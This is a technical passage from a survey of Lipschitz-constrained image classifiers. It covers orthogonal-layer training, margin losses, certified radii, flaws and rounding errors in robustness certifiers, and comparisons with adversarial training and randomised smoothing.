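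A second theorem removes this problem with constraints that a programmer can enforce. Its network needs only three more features than the input has numbers (3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image), but as many layers as the function requires. The network carries a copy of the image through every layer and computes the linear functions one at a time. Two of the extra features hold the numbers being compared, and the third holds the largest minimum found so far. The linear maps between the residual layers can expand Euclidean distances, but the constraints ensure that the whole network cannot.

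Both theorems concern functions with one output, so they cover a two-class problem, where the difference between the scores is a single number, but not a classifier with ten scores. Murari and colleagues also prove an approximation result for several outputs, but the networks in that result need not be 1-Lipschitz. These theorems also don't guarantee that training will find a good approximation or specify how many layers it would need.

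### Training directly on orthogonal matrices

With all the formulas so far, each training step computes Φ(θ) for every layer and backpropagates through that computation. LipNeXt instead has no free matrix θ. It starts from orthogonal matrices and changes each one only in ways that keep it orthogonal, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

An ordinary gradient step would not do. Suppose the current matrix X is the identity and the gradient G is the earlier example matrix, with rows (3, 0.5) and (0, 1). A step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives rows (0.7, −0.05) and (0, 0.9), which is no longer orthogonal. The method therefore splits XᵀG into a symmetric part, which would stretch or shrink X, and a skew-symmetric part, which would rotate it. The projected gradient keeps only the rotation:

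projected gradient = X · A, with A = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX)

In the example, A has rows (0, 0.25) and (−0.25, 0). A straight step along the projected gradient would still leave the set of orthogonal matrices, just as a straight step along a tangent leaves a circle. The exponential follows the curve instead:

X ← X · exp(−η·A)

where η is the learning rate. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. In the example, the update rotates X by 0.025 radians. In practice, LipNeXt uses the Adam optimiser, which replaces the current gradient with rescaled running averages. The pseudocode that Hu and colleagues print omits the multiplication by Xᵀ, without which the update is generally not skew-symmetric, so an implementer should follow the formula.

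Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be slow, but large networks train with small learning rates and the updates are tiny. LipNeXt therefore cuts off the series according to the size of the update, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

| Size of the update B | Approximation of exp(B) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | I + B + B²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | The same, plus B³/6 |
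| 0.25 to 1 | The same, plus B³/6 and B⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | Full exponential |

Below 0.05, the shortened series can stretch a difference by at most about two parts in ten million. A thousand such steps could still add up to 0.02%, so LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data. It computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and sets all the singular values to 1, which leaves UVᵀ. This takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once per pass.

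LipNeXt also makes training steadier by modifying Lookahead, a technique that normally averages the current weights with those from several steps earlier. Averaging two orthogonal matrices generally breaks orthogonality. For example, the average of the identity matrix and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector by 29%. LipNeXt instead goes back to the earlier matrix, adds up the updates made since then and applies half the sum as a single rotation.

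This kind of training works on square matrices but not on convolution kernels. Brau and colleagues know of no method that updates a kernel directly while keeping its convolution non-expansive. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions and moves information across the image by shifting channels. In each layer, a sixteenth of the channels shifts one pixel left, a sixteenth right, a sixteenth up and a sixteenth down, and the rest stay in place. Shifting only changes the positions of values, so it preserves the distance between any two inputs, provided that values shifted off one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.

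Hu and colleagues justify the design with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the channel and possibly flip its sign. The theorem holds only if the kernel is small compared with the image, a condition they do not state. For example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves distances on a row of three pixels that wraps around. For a 3×3 kernel, an image at least five pixels wide and high is large enough.

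One LipNeXt block combines these parts:

Y = Rᵀ · shift(R · (X + p))

output = β-Abs(M·Y + b)

R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel. R varies which combinations of channels the shift moves. The learned values p mark each position in the image, because an image that wraps around has no edges to indicate position. After the last block, the network takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all pixels, which is also non-expansive.

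Since the forward pass consists of plain matrix products and shifts, LipNeXt can train in bfloat16, a fast number format with only two to three significant decimal digits. BRO networks need complex numbers for their Fourier transforms and cannot make full use of such formats. On eight H100 cards, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass over ImageNet, while a BRO network with 86 million took 10.5. But rounding to bfloat16 can change a number by up to 0.4%, far more than the shortened exponential does. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, so the singular values of the final matrices need to be checked in higher precision.

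### Choosing a construction

Prach and colleagues recommend CPL when time and computing power are moderate. It trained fast, used little memory, did consistently well on three of their datasets and was clearly the best on the fourth, which had the largest images. But it is sensitive to the initial weights, and some training runs failed with numerical errors. They suggest SOC when time and computing power are plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when speed in deployment matters most.

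Every method had the same training time, up to 24 hours on one GPU, which is fairer than comparing published results from networks of very different sizes. Layers with a built-in skip connection (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did best, followed by those that start training as the identity (AOL and LOT). BCOP and Cayley, which have neither feature, did worst. The comparison predates BRO and LipNeXt, and all its networks used one basic design.

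A network's architecture can rule out some methods regardless of their speed. Most published code handles only the standard 3×3 convolution, while modern networks also use strides, which skip pixels, and grouped convolutions, which process sets of channels separately. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) built *Orthogonium*, a PyTorch library, to support these operations. Its default layer, adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC), extends BCOP to strides, groups, dilation (gaps between kernel entries) and the transposed convolutions that enlarge images. On ImageNet, with 256 images per batch, AOC took at most 1.13 times as long as plain convolutions.

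The library also improves some older methods. Its version of SOC computes the exponential of the kernel once per update instead of once per input, which replaces several convolutions with one that has a larger kernel. The speed gain is limited because graphics cards handle small kernels best, but the layer stores far fewer intermediate results. For fully connected layers, the library offers five ways to make a matrix orthogonal, including the exponential and the Cayley transform.

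Skip connections and normalisation also need replacements. One of Orthogonium's residual blocks sends half the channels through a branch and passes the other half on unchanged. Another takes a weighted average of the input and the branch's output, as Parseval networks do. The library replaces batch normalisation with a layer that subtracts averages but does not divide by standard deviations.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main drawback |
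|---|---|---|
| Little training time or memory, or large images | CPL | Two convolutions per layer, sensitive to initial weights |
| Plenty of computing power | SOC | Several convolutions per layer in the original version |
| Fast deployment, some contraction acceptable | AOL | Can shrink useful differences |
| Exact preservation of distances, or strides and groups | AOC | Weights take work to compute in training |
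| Very large network | LipNeXt | No learned convolution kernels, precision needs checking |

The code for any construction needs testing, because a small mistake can invalidate the guarantee without visibly affecting training. While testing their library, Boissin and colleagues found that the original code for HouseHolder, a reflection-based activation, lacked a factor of 1/√2. This made its Lipschitz constant √2 instead of 1, so ten such activations raise the product bound from 1 to 32. The technical appendix reports a similar failure for ECO, another orthogonal convolution, whose published code did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers in the networks tested.

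The appendix describes a test that exposed the ECO problem and needs little compute. It runs a batch of images through the network and computes, at each layer, the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase this number, so any increase proves that the layer is not 1-Lipschitz. If the number stays steady or falls, the layer may still expand differences in directions that do not occur in the batch. A sound check therefore also computes the spectral norm of every layer after training, with the padding and strides that the deployed network uses.

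Even correct code leaves small numerical errors. Orthogonium's tests accept singular values near 1, with a tolerance of 0.0001 to 0.005 depending on the method. If each of 50 layers had a norm of 1.0001, the product would be 1.005, which hardly matters. If each had a norm of 1.005, the product would be 1.28, and a guarantee computed with a constant of exactly 1 would overstate the safe distance by 28%. Dividing that distance by the product of rigorous upper bounds on the layers' norms corrects this.

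## Training for margin and certifying a radius

A smaller Lipschitz constant does not make a network more robust if the margin shrinks in proportion, as in the ten-layer network with halved weights. Dividing the final scores by a large enough number makes any classifier with a finite constant 1-Lipschitz, but the same perturbations still fool it.

Robustness should be judged by the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant. A large margin alone doesn't prove robustness, because multiplying the scores by 100 enlarges every margin without moving the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet has a margin of 10.2, which vanishes once the image has moved about 0.07 towards the decision boundary. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34 but keeps its prediction for every perturbation up to about 0.24.

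### From margin to radius

Let F(x) be the list of scores for an input x, L an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant under Euclidean distance, and M the margin at x. Then

certified radius = M / (√2 · L)

and no perturbation shorter than this can change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this and used it to certify networks that were too large for earlier methods.

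Suppose that a perturbation δ lowers the winning score by a and raises some other class's score by b. These are two entries in the list of score changes, so together they cannot be longer than the whole list:

a² + b² ≤ ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖² ≤ L² · ‖δ‖²

Since (a + b)² is never more than 2(a² + b²), it follows that

a + b ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖

The other class's score can reach the winner's only if a + b is at least the winner's lead over it, which is at least M. If δ is shorter than M / (√2 · L), no other class's score can reach the winner's.

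In general, the factor √2 cannot be smaller. For example, the function that maps a single number x to the two scores x/√2 and −x/√2 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its margin for positive x is √2·x. The formula gives a radius of x, which is the distance to the boundary at zero. Under the maximum norm, the factor is 2 instead of √2 because each of the two scores can change by the full L · ‖δ‖, where L is now the Lipschitz constant for that norm.

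In the ten-layer example, the scores are the two final features, and the Lipschitz constant is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.19.

| Version of the network | Lipschitz constant | Margin | Certified radius | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.19 | 0.225 | 0.0257 | 0.0363 |
| Original, scores divided by 100 | 0.0619 | 0.00225 | 0.0257 | 0.0363 |
| Expanding factor capped at 1 | 1 | 0.329 | 0.232 | 0.310 |

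The attack on this network had length 0.05, which was enough to cross the original network's decision boundary but is well inside the capped network's certified radius. The cap lowered the Lipschitz constant and also raised the margin, because the clean input's first feature no longer grows along with the perturbation.

Both certified radii are smaller than the true distance because the factor of √2 allows for two scores that move apart at the maximum rate. Here, only the first feature can change that fast. In the original network, the difference between the scores changes by at most 6.20 per unit of distance, while the formula allows for 8.76.

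A tighter version bounds each pair of classes separately. If the last layer is linear, with one row of weights w_i per class, and L′ is the constant of everything before it, then the winner y stays ahead of class i as long as

score of y − score of i > L′ · ‖w_y − w_i‖ · ‖δ‖

The final ReLU has no effect in this example, so the tenth layer can be treated as linear. This version raises the certified radius from 0.0257 to 0.0291 in the original network and from 0.232 to 0.244 in the capped one.

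A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a network that confidently labels a cat as a dog can have a large certified radius around the mistake. The usual measure is therefore certified robust accuracy (CRA), the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size. CRA is a lower bound on the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to that size.

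### Whether one constant for all inputs is enough

The formula uses a single constant for every input, although the network may be much steeper in some places than in others. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that this need not reduce the number of points that can be certified. If some network can certify a finite set of points with local constants, another classifier gives those points the same labels and certifies them with one global constant.

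If two points with different labels both have a certified radius of ε, they must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise some point would lie within ε of both and would have two labels. We can then give every location the label of its nearest point and use the distance to the resulting boundary as the score. This score changes by at most one unit per unit of distance and exceeds ε at each of the original points.

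The proof doesn't show that training can find such a function. On CIFAR-10, the product bound was 15.8 for Leino and colleagues' network, compared with tens of millions for a network with ordinary training. The steepest slope they found by searching their network was 11.0, so the bound was at most 44% too high. But the steepest slope they found close to a given image averaged only 3.7, so the slope was probably far from uniform. Using local constants might therefore have certified larger radii for many images.

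### Losses that enlarge the margin

Certifying a correct prediction at a target radius ε requires a margin greater than √2 · L · ε. For a 1-Lipschitz network and the common radius of 36/255, this margin is almost exactly 0.2. In training, M is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative when the network is wrong.

The simplest suitable loss is the hinge loss:

loss = max(0, √2 · L · ε − M)

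A hinge loss increases each input's margin only until it reaches the value needed to certify radius ε, so inputs already certified at that radius have no influence on training. Many training images may therefore end up with margins just above this value, and similar test images with slightly smaller margins then cannot be certified at ε.

Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Tsuzuku and colleagues adapt it by adding √2 · L · ε to every wrong class's score before computing the loss. The correct class then ranks first only if its score exceeds every other class's original score by more than this margin. Because the loss includes the Lipschitz constant L, training can also reduce the loss by lowering L. If ε is too large, however, the best solution is a constant function, which is stable but can't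 distinguish between classes.

Prach and Lampert, who introduced AOL, added a temperature t to this shifted cross-entropy. They divide the shifted scores by t and multiply the resulting loss by t. A low temperature makes the loss resemble the hinge. With a high temperature, training continues to increase margins that are already large. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve CRA at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

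Leino and colleagues' networks, called GloRo Nets, have an extra output that means "no certified answer". Its score is the highest value that any rival could reach within the target radius:

abstention score = highest value of (score of i + ε · K_i) among the other classes i

where K_i bounds how fast the difference between class i and the predicted class can change. If the abstention score is the highest, the network declines to answer. Otherwise, its prediction has a certified radius of at least ε. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the outputs and never counts abstention as correct. The layers need no built-in constraint, because a large K_i raises the abstention score and with it the loss. A variant adds up two terms, one for classifying correctly and one for keeping the abstention score low, so that a developer can weight them separately.

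The abstention score depends on only one competing class, which is a problem when there are many classes. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) tracked the runner-up class for each training image. In the first 100 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the runner-up changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Lowering the score of one competing class may therefore let another take its place.

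The proposed remedy, EMMA (efficient margin maximisation), raises the scores of all wrong classes at once, by amounts that adapt to what the network can already achieve. To each wrong class's score, it adds the correct class's current lead over that class, limited to between 0 and ε · K_i. Suppose the correct class scores 1, three others score 0.9, 0.85 and 0.1, and the required lead, ε · K_i, is 0.2 for each. GloRo sets the abstention score to 1.1, based only on the strongest rival. EMMA raises the first two rivals to 1, level with the correct class, and the third to 0.3. When an image is misclassified, EMMA adds nothing to the classes that outscore the correct one, so the network first learns to classify the image correctly.

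The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes training to increase the margin, measured by how much the loss falls per unit of extra margin. The values follow from the formulas for a two-class problem with a 1-Lipschitz network and a required margin of 0.2.

| Loss | Margin 0.1, not certified | Margin 0.3, certified | Margin 1, certified at five times the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
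| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Shifted, temperature 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Shifted, temperature 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.0003 |
| GloRo | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| EMMA | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

Except at a low temperature, the losses based on cross-entropy have almost as large a gradient on an input that has just been certified as on one that has not. Increasing the margin of a certified input can leave too little for another input. If two images of different classes are 1 apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than 1. Giving one of them a radius of 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for the other, which is below the target of 0.141.

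Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this argument in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. They measure the capacity of a family of networks by how well it can fit random labels, and prove that low capacity sets a lower bound on the average margin loss on the training data. Lipschitz networks have low capacity, so they cannot give every image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss therefore puts less emphasis on increasing the margin of inputs already well above the target, which leaves more capacity for the other inputs.

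They also criticise an earlier fix, which subtracts γ · max(M, 0) from the cross-entropy. This term rewards extra margin at the same rate γ however large the margin is, so it comes to dominate as the cross-entropy gradient shrinks. Its gradient also drops abruptly to zero when the network misclassifies an image.

### What margin training adds to small norms

Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their loss with three methods that restrain the weights without requiring a margin. They trained 16-layer Wide ResNets on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on them for 100 iterations.

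| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

The Parseval and spectral penalties did about as well as plain weight decay, while margin training more than doubled accuracy at 0.5 but lowered clean accuracy by two points. The margin may not explain all of the gain, because Lipschitz-margin training also takes account of the scaling factors in batch normalisation, which can undo the other methods' limits on the weights.

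The guarantees were much weaker than these results. Just over half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029, far below the smallest attack in the table. On a smaller convolutional network, margin training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The smallest perturbation an attack found on that network was typically only 1.72 times the certified radius. Margin training thus makes predictions more stable and brings the certified radius closer to the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

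### Constants that are too small

Underestimating L makes every certified radius too large by the same factor. Power iteration can cause this error because it approaches a layer's norm from below. The error does little harm during training, since an approximate constant is enough to guide the weight updates. Leino and colleagues run a few iterations per training step, then run the method to convergence after training.

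Tsuzuku and colleagues found that power iteration can seem to have converged but give the wrong value for batch normalisation layers, which scale each feature separately. Suppose that a layer multiplies feature 1 by 1 and feature 2 by 2, and the iteration has converged to the vector (0, 1). If training later raises the first factor to 5, an iteration that continues from this vector will still return 2 instead of 5. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid this by adding a little noise to the vector at every step.

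Gram iteration bounds the norm from above instead. It starts with A₀ = W and repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose:

A_(k+1) = A_kᵀ · A_k

Each step squares all the singular values. We can therefore bound the norm of W from above by applying the dense-layer bound (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) to A_n, the matrix after n steps, and then taking n square roots. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value much larger than the others. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose norm is 3, the bound is 3.162 before any steps, 3.009 after one and 3.00006 after two. Stopping early overestimates the norm, so the certified radius is smaller than it could be but still valid.

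Layers designed to be 1-Lipschitz can also exceed that constant. Lai and colleagues found that Newton's method, which LOT relies on, can fail to produce an orthogonal layer even in 64-bit arithmetic. This happened when they replaced the recommended identity initialisation with a common random one.

### A verified certifier and the flaws it exposed

A certifier based on a correct theorem can still issue false certificates if its code is wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that the reference code for GloRo networks could do this. They found the problem while writing their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for checking proofs about code.

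They trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy without robustness training. They then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. These changes cancel, so the predictions and the true Lipschitz constant stayed practically the same. But to avoid division by zero, the GloRo code added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector before dividing by it. Once the halved weights were small enough, this added amount was larger than the length itself. The vector then shrank with each iteration, and so did the estimated norm.

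For this network, the code calculated a CRA of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the code had certified all 8,682. Leino and colleagues had reported a CRA of 62.8% at the same radius for a network they had trained to be robust.

The code also handled ties incorrectly. When looking for the runner-up class, it excluded every class that shared the highest score instead of only the predicted class. If all the scores were equal, no runner-up was left and the code certified the prediction at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find these inputs by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues did so for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Rounding also caused the code to compute a Lipschitz constant of zero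 for a toy network with extremely small weights, and so to certify everything.

The Dafny certifier avoids all three problems. It uses Gram iteration and computes with exact fractions, and its proofs cover the code that runs. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of test images, almost as many as the 95.76% certified by the GloRo code on the same normally trained robust network. The slowest step was computing the norms, which took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, each prediction took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without offsets, and its proofs assume that the network computes without rounding.

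### Rounding in the network itself

Real networks round their calculations, which makes their output jump, so they are not Lipschitz functions. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether this can invalidate certificates from the verified certifier.

Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic did make some certificates wrong for normally trained networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, a search of the images around each certified test image found no counterexample, because the rounding errors were smaller than the slack in the certificates.

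However, certificates can be false if an attacker supplies the weights. Murray added an offset of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. Offsets do not affect a Lipschitz constant, so the certificates stayed practically the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the fine detail in the activations before the subtraction. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and 9,549 of the 10,000 had a certificate at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. Since the search can miss counterexamples, the true numbers may be higher.

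Murray's remedy adds a term for rounding to the required margin:

score of y − score of i > K_i · ε + E

Here E bounds the rounding error in the score difference at the clean input plus the largest such error within the radius. Murray verified the theory with a proof checker, although the program that applies it is ordinary Python. This certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier tests and certified nothing at the usual radii for the manipulated networks. It also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on the rounding error. This cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms to 19.5 seconds.

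The table gives the CRA for normally trained robust networks. For the last column, a second run of the network in 64-bit arithmetic replaces some worst-case estimates with measurements. EMNIST ByClass is a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes.

| Dataset and radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | Worst-case rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
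| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST ByClass, 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST networks have the same hidden layers, so size does not explain the difference between them. Rounding error grows with the length of the input, and Murray's bound on that length is 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 but only 35 times for EMNIST.

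Accounting for rounding error eliminated no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but all of them in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray's bounds become useless when the number of inputs to a layer, multiplied by the format's relative rounding error, reaches 1. That happens at 2,048 inputs for the standard 16-bit format and at only 256 for bfloat16, the format in which Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt. Graphics cards often add up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which is more accurate than these bounds assume, but Murray leaves that case to future work. A network trained in bfloat16 can still have a sound certificate, because 32-bit numbers can represent every bfloat16 weight exactly. A developer can convert the trained weights, recompute their norms and run the network in 32-bit arithmetic.

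### Checking a certificate

These failures suggest an order in which to check a certified network, starting with the errors that can affect every input at once.

1. **Recompute the norms from above.** Use Gram iteration or another method that cannot underestimate, on the final weights and with the padding, strides and normalisation of the deployed network. Then recalculate every radius with the new product. As a test of the code, double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next, leaving out the offsets or adjusting them to match. The radii should not change. An input with tied top scores should get a radius of zero.
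2. **Attack inside the certified radii.** Run an iterated Euclidean attack on the complete system, including any preprocessing, and limit each perturbation to that input's own radius. A single success proves that something is wrong. A failure proves little unless the same attack succeeds at larger distances, so increase the limit until it does.
3. **Measure the feature differences again, layer by layer.** Use the pairs of inputs from the attack and plain Euclidean distances, without dividing by layer size. No layer's amplification ratio may exceed its recomputed norm by more than rounding error, and in a 1-Lipschitz network the difference should never grow. If it does, the layer where it grows contains the fault.
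4. **State the norm and the radius.** A CRA means little without them, and it also needs the dataset and the number format in which the network runs.

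## What constrained networks achieve and what they cost

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, appears to have the highest certified robust accuracy (CRA) of any Lipschitz network. Later work in 2026 has focused more on sound certificates and well-calibrated confidence than on higher CRA. The table compares LipNeXt with BRO, the block-reflector network whose CRA it surpassed. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the training data for both networks also included images generated by a diffusion model.

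| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRO | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRO | 68 million | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRO | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
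| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's lead at radius 36/255 comes mostly from its size. Trained without generated images, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 71.2% of test images at that radius, and a BRO network with 68 million certified 70.6%. LipNeXt's main advantage is that it needs little enough compute to be practical to enlarge.

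Hu and colleagues trained one ImageNet network for radius 36/255 and another for radius 1 because the two radii are so far apart. LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network with residual layers, is the only other network in their comparison with a result at radius 1.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Trained for 36/255: clean, CRA | Trained for 1: clean, CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
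| BRO | 86 million | No | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
| BRO | 86 million | Yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

At radius 1, the largest LipNeXt improves on LiResNet by 8 points. At radius 36/255, it beats BRO, a network 23 times smaller, by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, but by only 0.5 points when BRO does. Generated images might help LipNeXt on ImageNet too, but Hu and colleagues don't report testing this.

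### Depth when no layer expands

In LipNeXt, the product bound is 1 at any depth. To test the effect of depth, Hu and colleagues measured CRA at radius 1 on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. In one series of networks they kept the width at 2,048 channels, so deeper networks had more parameters. In another they narrowed the deeper networks to keep each at about a billion parameters.

| Layers | Width 2,048: clean, CRA | Width for a billion parameters | Clean, CRA |
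|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7%, 22.4% | 8,192 | 49.5%, 28.6% |
| 16 | 43.5%, 24.7% | 5,792 | 50.4%, 29.2% |
| 32 | 45.8%, 26.2% | 4,096 | 51.7%, 30.0% |
| 64 | 47.0%, 26.9% | 2,896 | 51.2%, 29.6% |
| 128 | 47.5%, 26.8% | 2,048 | 50.1%, 28.9% |

At fixed width, CRA rose from 22.4% to 26.8% and levelled off after 64 layers. The levelling-off is somewhat uncertain because the last row gives two results for what should be the same network, with 128 layers and 2,048 channels. Its CRA is 26.8% in one series and 28.9% in the other, and Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, CRA was still rising at 128 layers.

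Much of the gain at fixed width probably comes from the sixteenfold increase in parameters. With the parameter count held constant, CRA stayed between 28.6% and 30.0% and peaked at 32 layers. Adding width raised CRA more than adding depth did for the same increase in parameters. At 32 layers, going from 1,024 to 4,096 channels also multiplied the parameters by 16 and raised CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%. Some of the benefit of depth may be specific to LipNeXt, which moves information across the image by only one position per layer, so a shallow LipNeXt can combine only nearby parts of the image before the final pooling step.

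Depth does not make a classifier fragile if no layer can expand the difference between clean and adversarial inputs. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary networks. Clean accuracy also changed with depth, and certified robust accuracy (CRA) may be well below the network's actual robust accuracy.

### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than Lipschitz-constrained ones on both clean and attacked images, but they have no guarantee of robustness. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *LiST*, using versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They varied the limit on the network's Lipschitz constant and attacked each network with AutoAttack at a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

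| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 | CRA at 36/255 (0.141) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | – |
| Adversarial | 87.0% | 61.9% | – |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was 10 percentage points higher than that of the best constrained network in the table, and its clean accuracy was 9 points higher. Shifting the loss to require larger margins brought one constrained network to 53.0% accuracy under attack and 63.1% certified accuracy, with 76.9% clean accuracy.

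The certificates can also greatly understate a network's robustness, so a low CRA doesn't mean that a network is easy to fool. With L = 32, the network withstood AutoAttack at 0.5 on 41.9% of images but could certify only 30.8% at 0.141, less than a third of that distance. With L = 128, it could certify almost no images but still withstood the attack on a third of them.

The strongest adversarially trained models are far ahead of this small ResNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a CIFAR-10 model with 95.5% clean accuracy and 87.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at a Euclidean distance of 0.5. The closest certified figure is LipNeXt's 55.8% at a distance of 108/255, or 0.424. The true gap in robustness could be much smaller than 31 points, because an attack can miss adversarial examples and a certificate can fail to cover images that are robust.

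Most prominent results for adversarial training use the maximum norm, so they cannot be compared directly with results certified in Euclidean distance. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list for a per-pixel limit of 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under attack. That limit allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, about twelve times the radius at which LipNeXt certifies 81.7%. On ImageNet, at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, a per-pixel limit of 4/255 allows a Euclidean distance of up to 6.1.

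Both kinds of network need only one pass to make a prediction. Both also take more computation to train than an ordinary network, either to generate attacks or to compute the constrained weights. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and found these average losses:

| Dataset and attack limit | Average loss of clean accuracy |
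|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, maximum norm, 4/255 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm, 8/255 | 17.5 points |

On CIFAR-100, the accuracy loss falls to 14.0 points if we compare only models with identical architectures. The loss is much larger for LipNeXt on ImageNet, where it reaches 57.0%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model in Bunzel's data and 78.8% for the most robust adversarially trained one.

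### Compared with randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier without constraining its layers. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority vote. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) identifies smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading current methods for certified robustness under the Euclidean norm.

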